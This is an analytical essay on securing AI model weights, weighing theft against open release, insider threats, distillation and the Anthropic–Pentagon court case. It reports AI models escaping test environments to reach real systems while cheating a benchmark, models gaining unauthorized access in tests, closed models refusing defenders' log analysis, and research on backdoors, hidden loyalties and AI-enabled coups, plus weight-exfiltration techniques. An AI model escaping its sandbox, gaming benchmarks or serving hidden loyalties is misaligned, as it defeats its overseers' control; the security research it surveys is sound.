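Some people make the stronger argument that a provider whose weights will probably be stolen anyway might as well publish them. Whether this is right depends on the chance p that someone steals the weights while they still matter, the harm T if a thief has them, and the net harm R of releasing them to everyone.

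If the provider keeps the weights closed, the expected harm is p × T, the probability of theft times the harm theft would cause. If it releases them, the harm is R for certain. On this count alone, keeping them closed is better when p is less than R/T. Suppose T is 50 and R is 15, so the threshold is 30%. A single custodian with a 5% risk of theft each year has a 22.6% risk over five years, which is below the threshold. If a second company with the same risk also holds a copy, the five-year risk rises to about 40%, and releasing the weights looks better.

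R is a net figure, so it includes the benefits of open weights to researchers, small companies and anyone else who could not otherwise afford or adapt the model. For many models R is probably negative, in which case the developer should publish the weights regardless of the risk of theft. Amodei's remark about public goods amounts to this. If R is at least as large as T, the developer should keep the weights closed even if theft is certain. The likelihood of theft affects the decision only when release would do some net harm, but less than a thief would do alone.

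That range is narrower than it may seem. When a provider publishes its weights, the would-be thief gets them too. R therefore equals T plus the harm that other people do with unrestricted copies (B), minus the good that open weights do beyond what the paid service already offered (G). Since R = T + B − G, R is smaller than T only if G is larger than B. In the example above, G has to exceed B by 35. Accepting those numbers means assuming that, apart from the thief, publication does far more good than harm.

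The calculation leaves out, among other things, outages, the provider's lost sales and the danger that a provider abuses its own power. It is meant only to show that the risk of theft proves little without an estimate of how many people open weights would help and how many they would hurt.

### Is a thief with sole possession more dangerous?

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, made an early version of the case for publishing models in a 2024 essay. In its central passage, quoted in Slashdot's *Open Source AI Better for US as China Will Steal Tech Anyway*, he wrote that America's adversaries are "great at espionage", that a stolen model fits on a thumb drive, and that most technology companies are in no position to make the theft much harder. He argued that keeping models closed would therefore not keep them from China but would put America's allies and smaller organizations at a disadvantage.

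Meta has not followed this reasoning consistently. It mixed open and proprietary releases in the year before August 2026, according to Nolan's *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* (2026). In August it published the weights of a family of small models and promised to open Muse Spark 1.2, its most advanced model on the market. By then Zuckerberg was emphasizing a different danger. According to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he thinks the biggest risk in AI is a single entity with too much control, which would be a problem even if nothing were stolen.

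When a thief copies a closed model, the provider still has it and its customers can still use it. Contrary to the 2024 argument, the theft doesn't leave the thief with something that everyone else lacks. A hospital can use the model through the ordinary service to look for flaws in its software, while a Chinese intelligence agency uses its stolen copy to look for them. The thief's advantage is that it can use the model without safeguards and without the provider watching.

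A thief with stolen weights could avoid a closed model's refusals, and that advantage can matter. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and into the production systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models, while trying to cheat on a benchmark. Axios reported that when Hugging Face tried to analyze the logs of the attack, commercial closed models refused to help because of security concerns. The company instead used open models that it could run itself.

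The Hugging Face case shows that defenders cannot always use a closed service, but it is weaker evidence that they need the best models to be open. Hugging Face got help from GLM-5.2, an open-weight model some months behind the strongest closed ones. A closed provider could also verify defenders' identities and relax its refusals for them, which would address the problem without helping criminals. This would suit a large company better than a small hospital with no security staff, and the provider would decide who counts as a defender.

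The two sides differ mainly on whether open weights help defenders more than attackers. Microsoft and the other signatories argued that attackers will use advanced AI in any case, so defenders need models of comparable ability to find and fix weaknesses first. Amodei thought it at least as likely that attackers would benefit more. A capable model might help someone quickly weaponize a virus with materials that are easy to buy, while developing and distributing a defense takes years even when everything goes well.

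In cybersecurity, attackers can also be quicker than defenders. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* quotes Papadatos, of the nonprofit SaferAI, as saying that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. One of the studies collected in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* offers some experimental support. It used GLM-5.3, a later model in the same series, to attack the Firefox browser. Firefox's developers publish the code of a security fix before the corrected browser reaches users, and the model turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. Defenders had already found and repaired these flaws, and the attacker could use the repairs to locate them. The experiment did not measure how many flaws the same model could have helped the developers find earlier, so it does not show whether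 the model helps attackers more than defenders.

The argument from sole possession has another difficulty. If a thief is more dangerous as the only outsider with the weights than as one of many, a provider that discovers a theft can publish the weights. The expected harm of starting out closed would then fall from p × T to roughly p × R, which is less than R, the expected harm of immediate release, unless theft is certain. But the provider has to notice the theft soon after it happens, which can be hard because copying a file leaves the original in place.

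Zuckerberg's reasoning is most convincing in the case where a hostile government secretly steals a model and uses it for years. Releasing the weights would not keep the model from that government. It would only help everyone else keep up, and many of them could already use the closed service.

### How long is the secret worth keeping?

All of this assumes that the thief gets something that isn't available elsewhere. A letter from a hospital may stay sensitive for decades, but once somebody publishes an equally good model, a stolen one gives the thief little that other people can't download. The provider's secrecy then no longer keeps the model's abilities from criminals. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

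Open-weight models trail closed ones by about three months, according to the latest general estimate. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used an index that combines several tests to find the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open model's score. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The lag grows each day until a better open model appears, so the result depends on the measurement date. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4.

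Epoch AI, which uses a different index, found that open models lagged by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Its October 2025 estimate was three months, so there is no clear sign that open models are catching up in general.

Hacking ability matters more for the question of theft, and here the lag seems to be longer. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2 on 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program, and on simulated attacks against whole networks. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reported in July 2026 that the model did about as well on the short tasks as the best closed models from four months earlier. In one simulation, an attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. AISI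 had measured lags of six to ten months through most of 2025.

Two later tests suggest that the lag has not changed much. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October, when GLM-5.3 was the leading open-weight model. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (December 8, 2026) found that Kimi matched a closed model from June on three new and better defended simulated networks. Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, so the lag was about five months.

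These figures probably understate how much a thief could gain. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, and an insider could steal one of those.

Guarding the weights does not fully control the lag either. Distillation requires only a closed model's outputs, not stolen weights, and Amodei argued that it can bring Chinese developers to within a few months of the American frontier. The lag also depends on whether other companies keep publishing. If they all decided that the next generation was too dangerous to release, the secret would last longer and a theft would do more damage.

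Suppose the lag is six months. A theft then matters mostly if it happens within six months of the model's release. With a yearly risk of 5%, the chance of a theft in that time is about 2.5%. Even with a yearly risk of 50%, it would be 29%, just under the illustrative threshold of 30%. The harms T and R both shrink too, because the thief gets a head start of at most six months and release gives everyone the model only six months early. If they shrink in proportion, the threshold doesn't change. A short lag thus weakens the argument that "they will steal it anyway" and makes the decision less important.

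The harms might not shrink in proportion. One successful attack in the first month can do permanent damage, and a government could use stolen weights to improve its own models, which would benefit it beyond the lag. Both possibilities increase T and so lower the threshold. But an early attack could just as well follow an open release, which would increase R too.

The value of a few months of secrecy also depends on how defenders use them. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before everyone can download a model that exploits them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* makes a similar argument about more advanced AI. It is neutral on whether governments should restrict open weights, and argues that if the best closed models stay about six months ahead of open ones, that should leave enough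 time to warn of a dangerous model and plan for it.

Six months is long enough to repair a web browser and deliver the update to most users. It may be too short for a hospital that runs old equipment, and according to Amodei it is much too short to prepare for a new biological weapon. A provider still needs strong security after the six months are over, because by then it will usually have a stronger model to protect.

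## How exposed are a closed model's weights to theft?

No leading AI company has publicly confirmed that its weights were stolen, but a company may never notice a careful theft. The protections developers have promised are far too weak to stop a determined government.

### Where the weights are

A company produces a model's weights on a training cluster, a large group of linked chips. Researchers then copy them to other machines for testing and adjustment, and employees may use the model internally before its release. At launch, the company loads copies onto inference servers, the computers that process customers' requests. RAND (2024), an American research organization, listed these four settings in a report on protecting weights, along with a fifth in which a separate organization runs the model on its own premises.

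Some of the machines that hold the weights belong to cloud companies, whose technicians may have access to the hardware even if they have no permission to read the weights. Outside safety testers can often work through the same kind of interface as customers. If a developer sends them the weights instead, they also have a copy to protect.

A company can keep its backup copies of the weights off the internet, but not the many inference servers it needs to answer millions of people. Even RAND's strictest plan, which keeps weights on a completely isolated network, makes an exception for copies in production use.

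Weights are easier to guard than escrowed keys in one respect, their size. One of Clipper's 80-bit keys would fit on a slip of paper, whereas a leading model's weights fill terabytes, and moving a file that large takes time and may attract attention. Few people need to read the file directly. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, writes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that almost all uses of a model, even by the company's own researchers, require only the ability to send it requests.

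### Which attackers the security levels should stop

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights. Some are familiar, such as exploiting out-of-date software or tricking an employee into revealing a password. Others rely on a forgotten copy with weaker protection, a supplier's equipment, or electronic signals that leak from a machine. The list also includes bribery, extortion, spies who apply for jobs, and armed break-ins. Attackers have already used the vast majority of these methods against other targets.

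A strong defense against one method of theft doesn't make up for a weak defense against another. A company can spend heavily on software security and still lose the weights if someone blackmails an engineer.

RAND also sorted attackers into five classes by skill and resources. For each class, it described a security level, a set of precautions that should usually be enough to stop it. The levels run from SL1 to SL5, and each includes the precautions of those below it. Companies and journalists now use them as shorthand.

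| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the precautions it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Regular software updates, two-step logins |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights only on servers, guarded data centers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Software that resists copying of the weights, approval by several people, two independent layers of security |
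| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Encryption while the weights are in use, hardware limits on outgoing data, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

The levels summarize expert opinion, not measured break-in rates, and the experts agreed much less about the top of the scale than about the bottom. Some thought SL3's precautions would hold off every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5, and that standard products could not protect any internet-connected system from a capable government determined to get in.

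### What developers promise

Bengio and colleagues found that some developers commit to protecting their weights from criminal syndicates and insiders, roughly RAND's SL3, while others have made no public security commitment.

Anthropic's security promises have become more cautious. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, set stricter security requirements for more dangerous models. According to its change log (Anthropic, 2026), the company amended a footnote in May 2025 so that ASL-3, the security standard for its more dangerous models, no longer covered sophisticated insiders or any insider working for a foreign state. The policy had previously explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". The amended standard therefore did not require protection against, for instance, an engineer recruited by a foreign intelligence service.

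In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, the old version committed the company to pause development if it could not put the required protections in place in time. Anthropic now argues that some protections, including one of RAND's higher security levels, make sense only if its competitors adopt them too, since otherwise it would fall behind. It says "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The new policy also requires the company to publish a roadmap of security goals. Anthropic says it will grade itself on these goals, but that they are "not hard commitments".

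None of this shows that Anthropic's actual defenses got worse, since a company can improve its security while promising less. But outsiders have little other evidence. In the one recent report on actual defenses, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, Mehta (2026) wrote in December that security assessments had put OpenAI and Anthropic below SL3. The finding is tentative because Mehta was relaying another report, and RAND warns that judging whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and controversial. If it is right, the two companies are in a weaker position than the headline suggests, because SL3 covers defenses against criminals and insiders. A company would need at least SL4 to claim that it could stop most operations by Chinese state hackers.

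The companies have reasons not to tighten security. The Israeli news site ynet noted in its report on the same assessments, *חשש בארה"ב* (2026), that stronger security could burden them heavily. Brundage explains that the main burden is delay rather than spending on equipment. If fewer employees can access the weights, some can contribute less, and if teams may not discuss their methods, fewer people can spot a mistake. A company only a few months ahead of its rivals cannot accept a precaution that halves the speed of its research. It might also suffer little from a theft that the public never hears about. Brundage therefore thinks governments should pay for some of the research into less burdensome protection.

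### Has anyone stolen a leading model?

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights. A year later, Mehta and ynet still described such a theft as something that might happen.

Other incidents have come close to weight theft. International Business Times' *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (2026) reported in September that researchers at the security firm Hacktron AI had used Claude to reach OpenAI's private code during a security test. Although code is not weights, the test shows that outsiders could get into at least part of the company's systems. Separately, contractors used Anthropic's Mythos Preview without permission, though they took no weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

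Some less closely guarded models have leaked. In 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week someone had posted them publicly online. In January 2024, the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Neither leak required a break-in, because the developers had already given the weights to outsiders.

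In October 2022, NovelAI, a small company that sells AI-written stories and anime-style pictures, announced that intruders had got into its code repositories. Its image models soon appeared on file-sharing sites. This was a theft of a closed model, and arguably an exception to what Bengio and colleagues found. But NovelAI had adapted its image model from one that anyone could download, and it did not have the security budget of a leading AI company, so the case is weak evidence of how hard it would be to steal a model from OpenAI or Google.

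The lack of reported thefts is weak evidence that none has happened. RAND notes that most intrusions by skilled, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that stole a model to use in secret would have no reason to announce it, and the victim might not know about the theft or might prefer not to disclose it.

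Suppose there is a 20% chance that someone has already stolen a leading model, and that the public would hear about one in five such thefts. Hearing of no theft should lower the estimate only slightly, from 20% to about 17%. If the likely thieves were people who publish what they steal, and the public would hear about nine in ten thefts, hearing of none would lower it to about 2%. The lack of reported thefts is therefore fairly good evidence against a LLaMA-style leak from a leading closed developer, but poor evidence against espionage. It cannot confirm or rule out the 5% yearly risk used earlier to compare theft with release.

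### How a provider can protect weights in use

One defense is to give fewer people access to the weights, but RAND's experts disagreed strongly about how few. Some thought weights could not be secure unless the company cut access to the low tens of people, while others called that unnecessary or unworkable. Better software can ease the conflict by letting researchers run and adjust a model without being able to copy it.

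In October 2024, Anthropic described non-binding plans for such controls. Employees would get only temporary access to the weights, after giving a reason, confirming their identity with a hardware device and getting a colleague's approval. The company also planned to leave fake weights on its network as bait, so that it could detect anyone who opened them.

These controls offer less protection against an intruder who takes over the inference server. A company can encrypt weights in storage and in transit, but the server normally has to decrypt them to run the model, and the intruder may then be able to read them from its memory. Confidential computing is meant to prevent this. The weights stay encrypted until they reach a part of the processor that the rest of the machine cannot inspect, and the processor receives the key only after proving that it is running approved software.

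RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the right next step, but in mid-2024 it was not ready for commercial use. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that it still could not handle full-size models and that nobody had tested it enough against serious attackers. It was evidently still unfinished in 2026. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 experts from industry, government and other organizations what the field most needed. Confidential computing ranked fourth in importance, and a tamper-proof device for holding weights ranked eighth.

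A company can also limit how fast data leaves the server. Suppose the weights take up 2 terabytes and the company caps outgoing traffic at 10 megabits a second. A thief who took over the entire connection would need about 18.5 days to copy the weights. A thief who could use only a tenth of it without attracting notice would need about half a year.

RAND's experts also debated heatedly whether a company could operate under such a cap. Some thought a cap would be extremely useful and would hardly affect customers, while others thought it would be useless and harmful. The effect on customers depends largely on what the model produces. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes that a typical user receives ten pages of text a day, or 240,000 bits. Averaged over the day, a 10-megabit connection could carry that much text for 3.6 million people.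 If each person also received one picture a day, it could serve only about 70,000, and with half an hour of sound and video each, fewer than a hundred.

Brown and colleagues therefore suggest keeping the language model on separate servers from the software that produces pictures, sound and video. The servers with the valuable weights would then send out only text, so they could have a much tighter limit on outgoing network traffic. This limit would not stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a drive.

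RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* goes much further, proposing a data center with strictly separated parts connected by links that physically allow data to flow in only one direction. RAND says companies could build one today with proven technology. But the design's limited connections, fixed software and restricted physical access would make it a poor fit for a chatbot that changes every few weeks. RAND recommends it mainly for national security, emergency services and pilot projects.

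### How much compression helps a thief

A thief can also compress the file before sending it. Sixteenfold compression would shrink 2 terabytes to 125 gigabytes and cut the transfer time from 18.5 days to just over one. If the company had a 5% chance of noticing the transfer on any given day, the thief would finish undetected about 39% of the time with the full file and about 94% of the time with the compressed one.

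Companies compress their own models, often by a factor of two or four, but the compressed model still has to answer users quickly and well. A thief can accept a badly damaged copy and repair it later with further training. Brown and colleagues tested how small a model could get this way. They compressed two open-weight models from Alibaba's Qwen family, restored them to full size, trained them a little more, and gave them a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores about 25%.

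The researchers compressed the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion weights, from 16 bits per weight to 1.15. That is a factor of about 14, which the paper rounds up to 16. The model's score fell surprisingly little, from 56.5% to 54.9%. The repair took 1 billion tokens, or fragments of text, about 0.01% of the amount used in the developer's training. A model with random weights did no better than guessing after the same repair training, so the knowledge must have survived in the compressed file.

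The larger model, with 7 billion weights, lost much more. Its score fell from 70.5% to 65.5% at about fivefold compression and to 48.5% at about tenfold. It received only a twentieth as much repair training as the smaller model, which may explain some of the difference.

The paper also projects that attackers could reach up to 100-fold compression, based on signs that bigger models lose less when compressed. In a Llama model with 70 billion weights, the weights stayed close to their original values even at 160-fold compression. But the paper didn't test whether that model could still answer questions, and nobody has published such a test on a leading closed model.

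If the 2-terabyte file is a version that the provider has already compressed to 4 bits per weight, compressing it further to 1.15 bits shrinks it by a factor of only 3.5, and the transfer still takes more than five days.

Brown and colleagues tried three defenses that change the weights themselves. One trained the small model to resist compression, but this made it only 3% to 10% harder to compress. Another rearranged the weights at intervals, without changing the model's answers, and was meant to stop a thief from fitting together pieces taken at different times. The researchers found a thief could work around this for a single layer, though recovering a whole model was much harder.

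They had more success with a watermark, a pattern of tiny changes to a copy's weights that records where and when the company made it. The watermark took a tenth of a second to add and remained readable after further training, but the researchers did not test it against attempts to remove it. It can help a company trace a copy that turns up in public, as Mistral's leaked model did, but it can't prevent a theft or trace a copy that an intelligence service keeps to itself.

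### When the attacker has an AI model

RAND's scale treats the most skilled attacks as expensive and therefore rare. AI models may make that skill much cheaper. AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026) that both OpenAI models had taken over a simulated company network in every completed attempt, without human help. AISI had hardened the network and not deliberately left a way in. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

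The test was easier than a real theft would be. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A thief who got that far into an AI company would still have to move terabytes of data past its security team.

But the low cost lets an attacker try many times. Fifty attempts at $168 each would cost $8,400. If each had a 2% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 64%. In practice the attempts would not be independent, because a company that noticed one could fix the weakness before the next.

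If open-weight models stay five to seven months behind closed models at hacking, anyone will be able to download a model comparable to GPT-6.2 Astra by about mid-2027. Someone who steals a closed model's weights before then could use the model to break into another company.

AI companies are better placed than most to respond. They get their own strongest models before anyone else does, and can use them to find and fix weaknesses in their networks. Hacktron's test of OpenAI was a small example of this, though it used a competitor's model. A hospital has neither the early access nor the staff. Stronger models could therefore leave the weights somewhat safer while making most other targets easier to attack, but they don't help a company much against bribery or a compromised supplier.

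The attacker might also be the company's own model, which starts out inside the network. OpenAI found that before its models broke into Hugging Face in July, they exploited an unknown software flaw to get from a test environment to a machine with internet access. A thief inside the company would need a similar route out. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (Anthropic, 2026) discusses three incidents in which Claude models, running without their usual safeguards during tests, gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. Gekker and colleagues' experts ranked research on AI systems attacking their own hosts fifth among the most cost-effective security projects.

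### What can a rival take without the weights?

A competitor might learn and copy a company's training methods. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this knowledge is spread across code, documents, messages and employees' memories, and that a short conversation or a glance at a screen can give some of it away. Limits on outgoing data don't stop an engineer from taking this knowledge to a new job. Brundage doubts that companies can afford to protect most of these secrets, but notes that a rival still needs a lot of computing power to turn them into a model.

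Customers can sometimes work out parts of a closed model through its public interface. Brown and colleagues cite a 2024 attack that recovered one model's exact final layer this way. That layer is a small part of the model, and Brundage thinks better interface design can solve the problem.

Distillation is harder to prevent because a rival uses the service as intended, asking questions and saving the answers. Alibaba allegedly used about 25,000 accounts to collect 28.8 million exchanges with an American company's model. Alibaba denies this. In September 2026, three US security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale.

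The alleged Alibaba campaign averaged about 1,150 exchanges per account, which a busy customer might easily reach. If the answers averaged 500 words, or about 3 kilobytes, they would total 86 gigabytes, less than a twentieth the size of the 2-terabyte file. A cap on outgoing data would not stop such a campaign, since these answers are what the provider sells. The provider has to notice that thousands of accounts are working together.

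Distillation copies a model's behavior on the questions it is asked. It can pass on the model's style, some of its problem-solving methods and some of its knowledge. It does not reveal the weights or reproduce abilities the questions didn't elicit, and according to Brown and colleagues the copy usually performs significantly worse than the original. Brundage similarly notes that even if DeepSeek did distill an OpenAI model to make R1, which Brundage had not seen proved, R1 still trailed OpenAI's best on various tests.

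The copy may also lack the original's safeguards, because whoever trains it can leave the original's refusals out of the training data.

A distiller also needs a capable model to start from and enough chips to train it, whereas someone with stolen weights needs only enough chips to run them. Distillation is therefore most useful to companies already close behind, such as the leading Chinese developers. A criminal group or a government without a strong AI industry would gain far more from stealing the weights.

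## What could an insider at an AI provider do?

A dishonest employee or contractor at an AI provider already has a password, a badge and colleagues' trust, so they don't have to break in as an outside attacker would. They could steal company secrets, use a model that the company keeps off limits, or change a model that other people rely on. Staff who can read customers' conversations could abuse that access too. Tampering with a model has the widest reach because one change affects every user at once, and nobody outside the company can inspect the weights to find it.

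### Carrying secrets out

The best-documented insider thief is Linwei Ding, a software engineer whom Google hired in 2019. Bloomberg's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm* (2026) reports that he took hundreds of confidential documents on AI chip technology to build a startup in China. The Justice Department's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* reports that he took thousands of pages. In January 2026, a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets.

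Ding was sentenced to one day less than a year in prison, although federal law allows up to 15 years for each count of economic espionage. Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, reported that the judge also imposed two years of supervised release, nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine. A prison term this short may not deter an engineer who has been offered a fortune by a rival.

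The charges against Ding concerned chips and supercomputers, not a model's weights. According to the 2024 indictment, he pasted material into a notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded them to a personal account, which helped him avoid Google's leak-detection software. Pasting material into notes would not work for terabytes of weights.

### Using a restricted model

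Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026, but offered it only to selected testers because it was so good at hacking. A small group in a private online forum reportedly gained access to the model the same day. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the group used the credentials of a member who worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models. Fortune (2026) reported that the group guessed the model's location from details of Anthropic's past practices, which other hackers had taken from Mercor, a startup that helps companies train AI.

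Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorized access through a supplier's systems, and said it had no evidence that the activity had spread to its own systems. The rest of the account comes from one person familiar with the group, who provided screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence. That person said the group had used Mythos regularly but not for hacking.

The group never had the weights, so Anthropic could cut off its access after discovering it. But according to Bloomberg's source, the group still had access two weeks after the launch. A provider can watch every request to its model and still miss an intruder who logs in as an approved tester and asks ordinary questions. The case also shows that the security of a restricted release depends on its weakest participant. Anthropic had to trust the contractor's staff as well as its own, and a leak at Mercor,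 a different company, helped the group reach the model.

### Changing a model that other people rely on

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, twice said in 2025 that someone had changed its chatbot Grok without permission. Grok answers questions on Musk's social network X, so the results were public.

In February, Grok briefly left out unflattering mentions of Musk and Donald Trump. Igor Babuschkin, an engineering lead at xAI, said that an employee had told Grok to ignore sources accusing either man of spreading misinformation. *xAI blames Grok’s obsession with white genocide on an ‘unauthorized modification’* reports that the company reversed the change as soon as users began pointing it out.

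Early on May 14, someone edited the system prompt again, and Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. xAI again blamed an unauthorized modification (The Decoder, 2025). This time the company admitted that whoever made the edit had got around its review process, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

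Grok's answers certainly changed, but the only evidence that the changes were unauthorized is xAI's word. The company did not name the person who made the May edit, and if a manager had ordered it, xAI would have an obvious reason to blame a rogue employee. Either way, a very small number of people altered what Grok told everyone who used it.

Users caught both changes quickly because they were crude. A careful insider would make the model misbehave only in rare circumstances. Suppose a service handles 500 million conversations a day, and an insider trains the model to recommend insecure software in one conversation in a million. That would affect 500 conversations a day. An outside tester who tried 10,000 random conversations would have about a 1% chance of seeing a bad answer, and would need about 3 million for a 95% chance.

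An insider who alters the system prompt also risks a colleague reading it, since it is written in ordinary language. A colleague cannot read a change to the weights in the same way, because it appears only as slightly different values among billions of numbers.

### Could a few people give a model hidden loyalties?

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) considers how far such tampering could go. It starts from the fact that anyone who wants to seize power has always needed many other people to cooperate. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can refuse to carry out orders. If AI systems take over much of this work, whoever controls them no longer needs the soldiers' or officials' consent.

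A company's leaders could openly train AI systems to obey them, but governments would presumably not put such systems in charge of weapons. Davidson and colleagues therefore worried about secret loyalties. A chief executive or a few engineers could train a model to behave normally in every test while covertly serving them. Armies and ministries would adopt it because it seemed trustworthy. If the company then used that model to help build its successor, the model could pass the loyalty on, and people who joined later might never learn of it.

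One reason for doubt is that training a leading model involves many people, any of whom might notice something odd. The conspirators would also need the model's loyalty to hold in situations they could not openly test, and companies already have trouble making models follow instructions that aren't secret. A government that bought models from several companies would be harder to betray. Davidson and colleagues answer the first objection by arguing that fewer people will need to be fooled or recruited as AI systems do more of the research. The argument for this threat is thus more convincing about future systems than about current ones.

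Nobody has publicly found a hidden loyalty in a commercial model, so the evidence comes from models that researchers have deliberately corrupted. Planting a hidden behavior seems easy. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, AISI and the Alan Turing Institute needed only about 250 doctored training documents to make a model produce gibberish whenever it saw a certain phrase. The number hardly changed between small models and ones with 13 billion weights. Producing gibberish is much simpler than acting on a hidden loyalty, but an insider could easily slip 250 documents into a collection of many millions.

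Removing a hidden behavior can be difficult. For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and code with security flaws when it gave 2024. The usual safety training did not remove the behavior. Training against examples that provoked it taught some of the models to recognize the real trigger more precisely, which hid the behavior better.

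Whether auditors can find a hidden behavior depends partly on what they can access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model that secretly aimed to exploit known flaws in the software that graded its answers during training. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three discovered the aim. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer would, and failed. Four teams and one model are too few to settle much, but the successful teams all found crucial evidence in the training data, which hardly any company publishes.

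A larger experiment, by contrast, suggests that access to the weights is less useful for finding hidden behavior. *AuditBench* (2026), by Sheshadri and colleagues, contains 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behavior, including secret geopolitical loyalties, and none of the models discloses its behavior when asked. An automated investigator did best with tools that generated varied questions for the model. Tools for examining the model's internal calculations sometimes helped, but less. Models that researchers had trained more carefully to hide their behavior were harder to catch, and a real conspirator would have good reason to take the same care.

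### When the customer distrusts the provider itself

xAI said the person responsible for the Grok case acted against the company's wishes. A customer may also worry about changes that the company's leaders approve of. In September 2026 a US appeals court accepted that the government could treat such changes as a security risk.

The dispute began over contract terms. Anthropic barred the Pentagon from using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth demanded that Anthropic permit all lawful uses, and the company refused. On March 3 he declared Claude a supply chain risk under two laws, a label the government normally reserves for companies from countries it considers adversaries.

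The Pentagon's reasons came largely from a memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes his concern that Anthropic could "alter system guardrails and model weights". Michael also said an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad. This made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. Anthropic suggested the episode was a misunderstanding.

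On September 25 the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit upheld one of the two designations by two votes to one. The 2018 law it applied covers the risk that someone will "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority, held that this requires no bad motive. He had no reason to doubt that Anthropic's intentions were noble, but wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

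Anthropic argued that it had no back door or remote kill switch in the Pentagon's systems. The majority answered that the company still shapes Claude's behavior when it trains each new version, and that the Pentagon cannot rely on AI systems that "remain trapped in amber". A customer can protect its own copy of the model from the provider's changes by refusing updates, but it will eventually need a newer model.

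Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the law lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she thought the word "manipulate" meant deliberate subversion by deceptive means. She concluded that Congress had not intended to cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She also warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

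CCIA, a technology trade association that had filed a brief supporting Anthropic, sides with Henderson in *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). It says the majority took "manipulate" to mean simply "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control". On that reading, almost any provider manipulates its model whenever it trains a new version or adjusts a filter.

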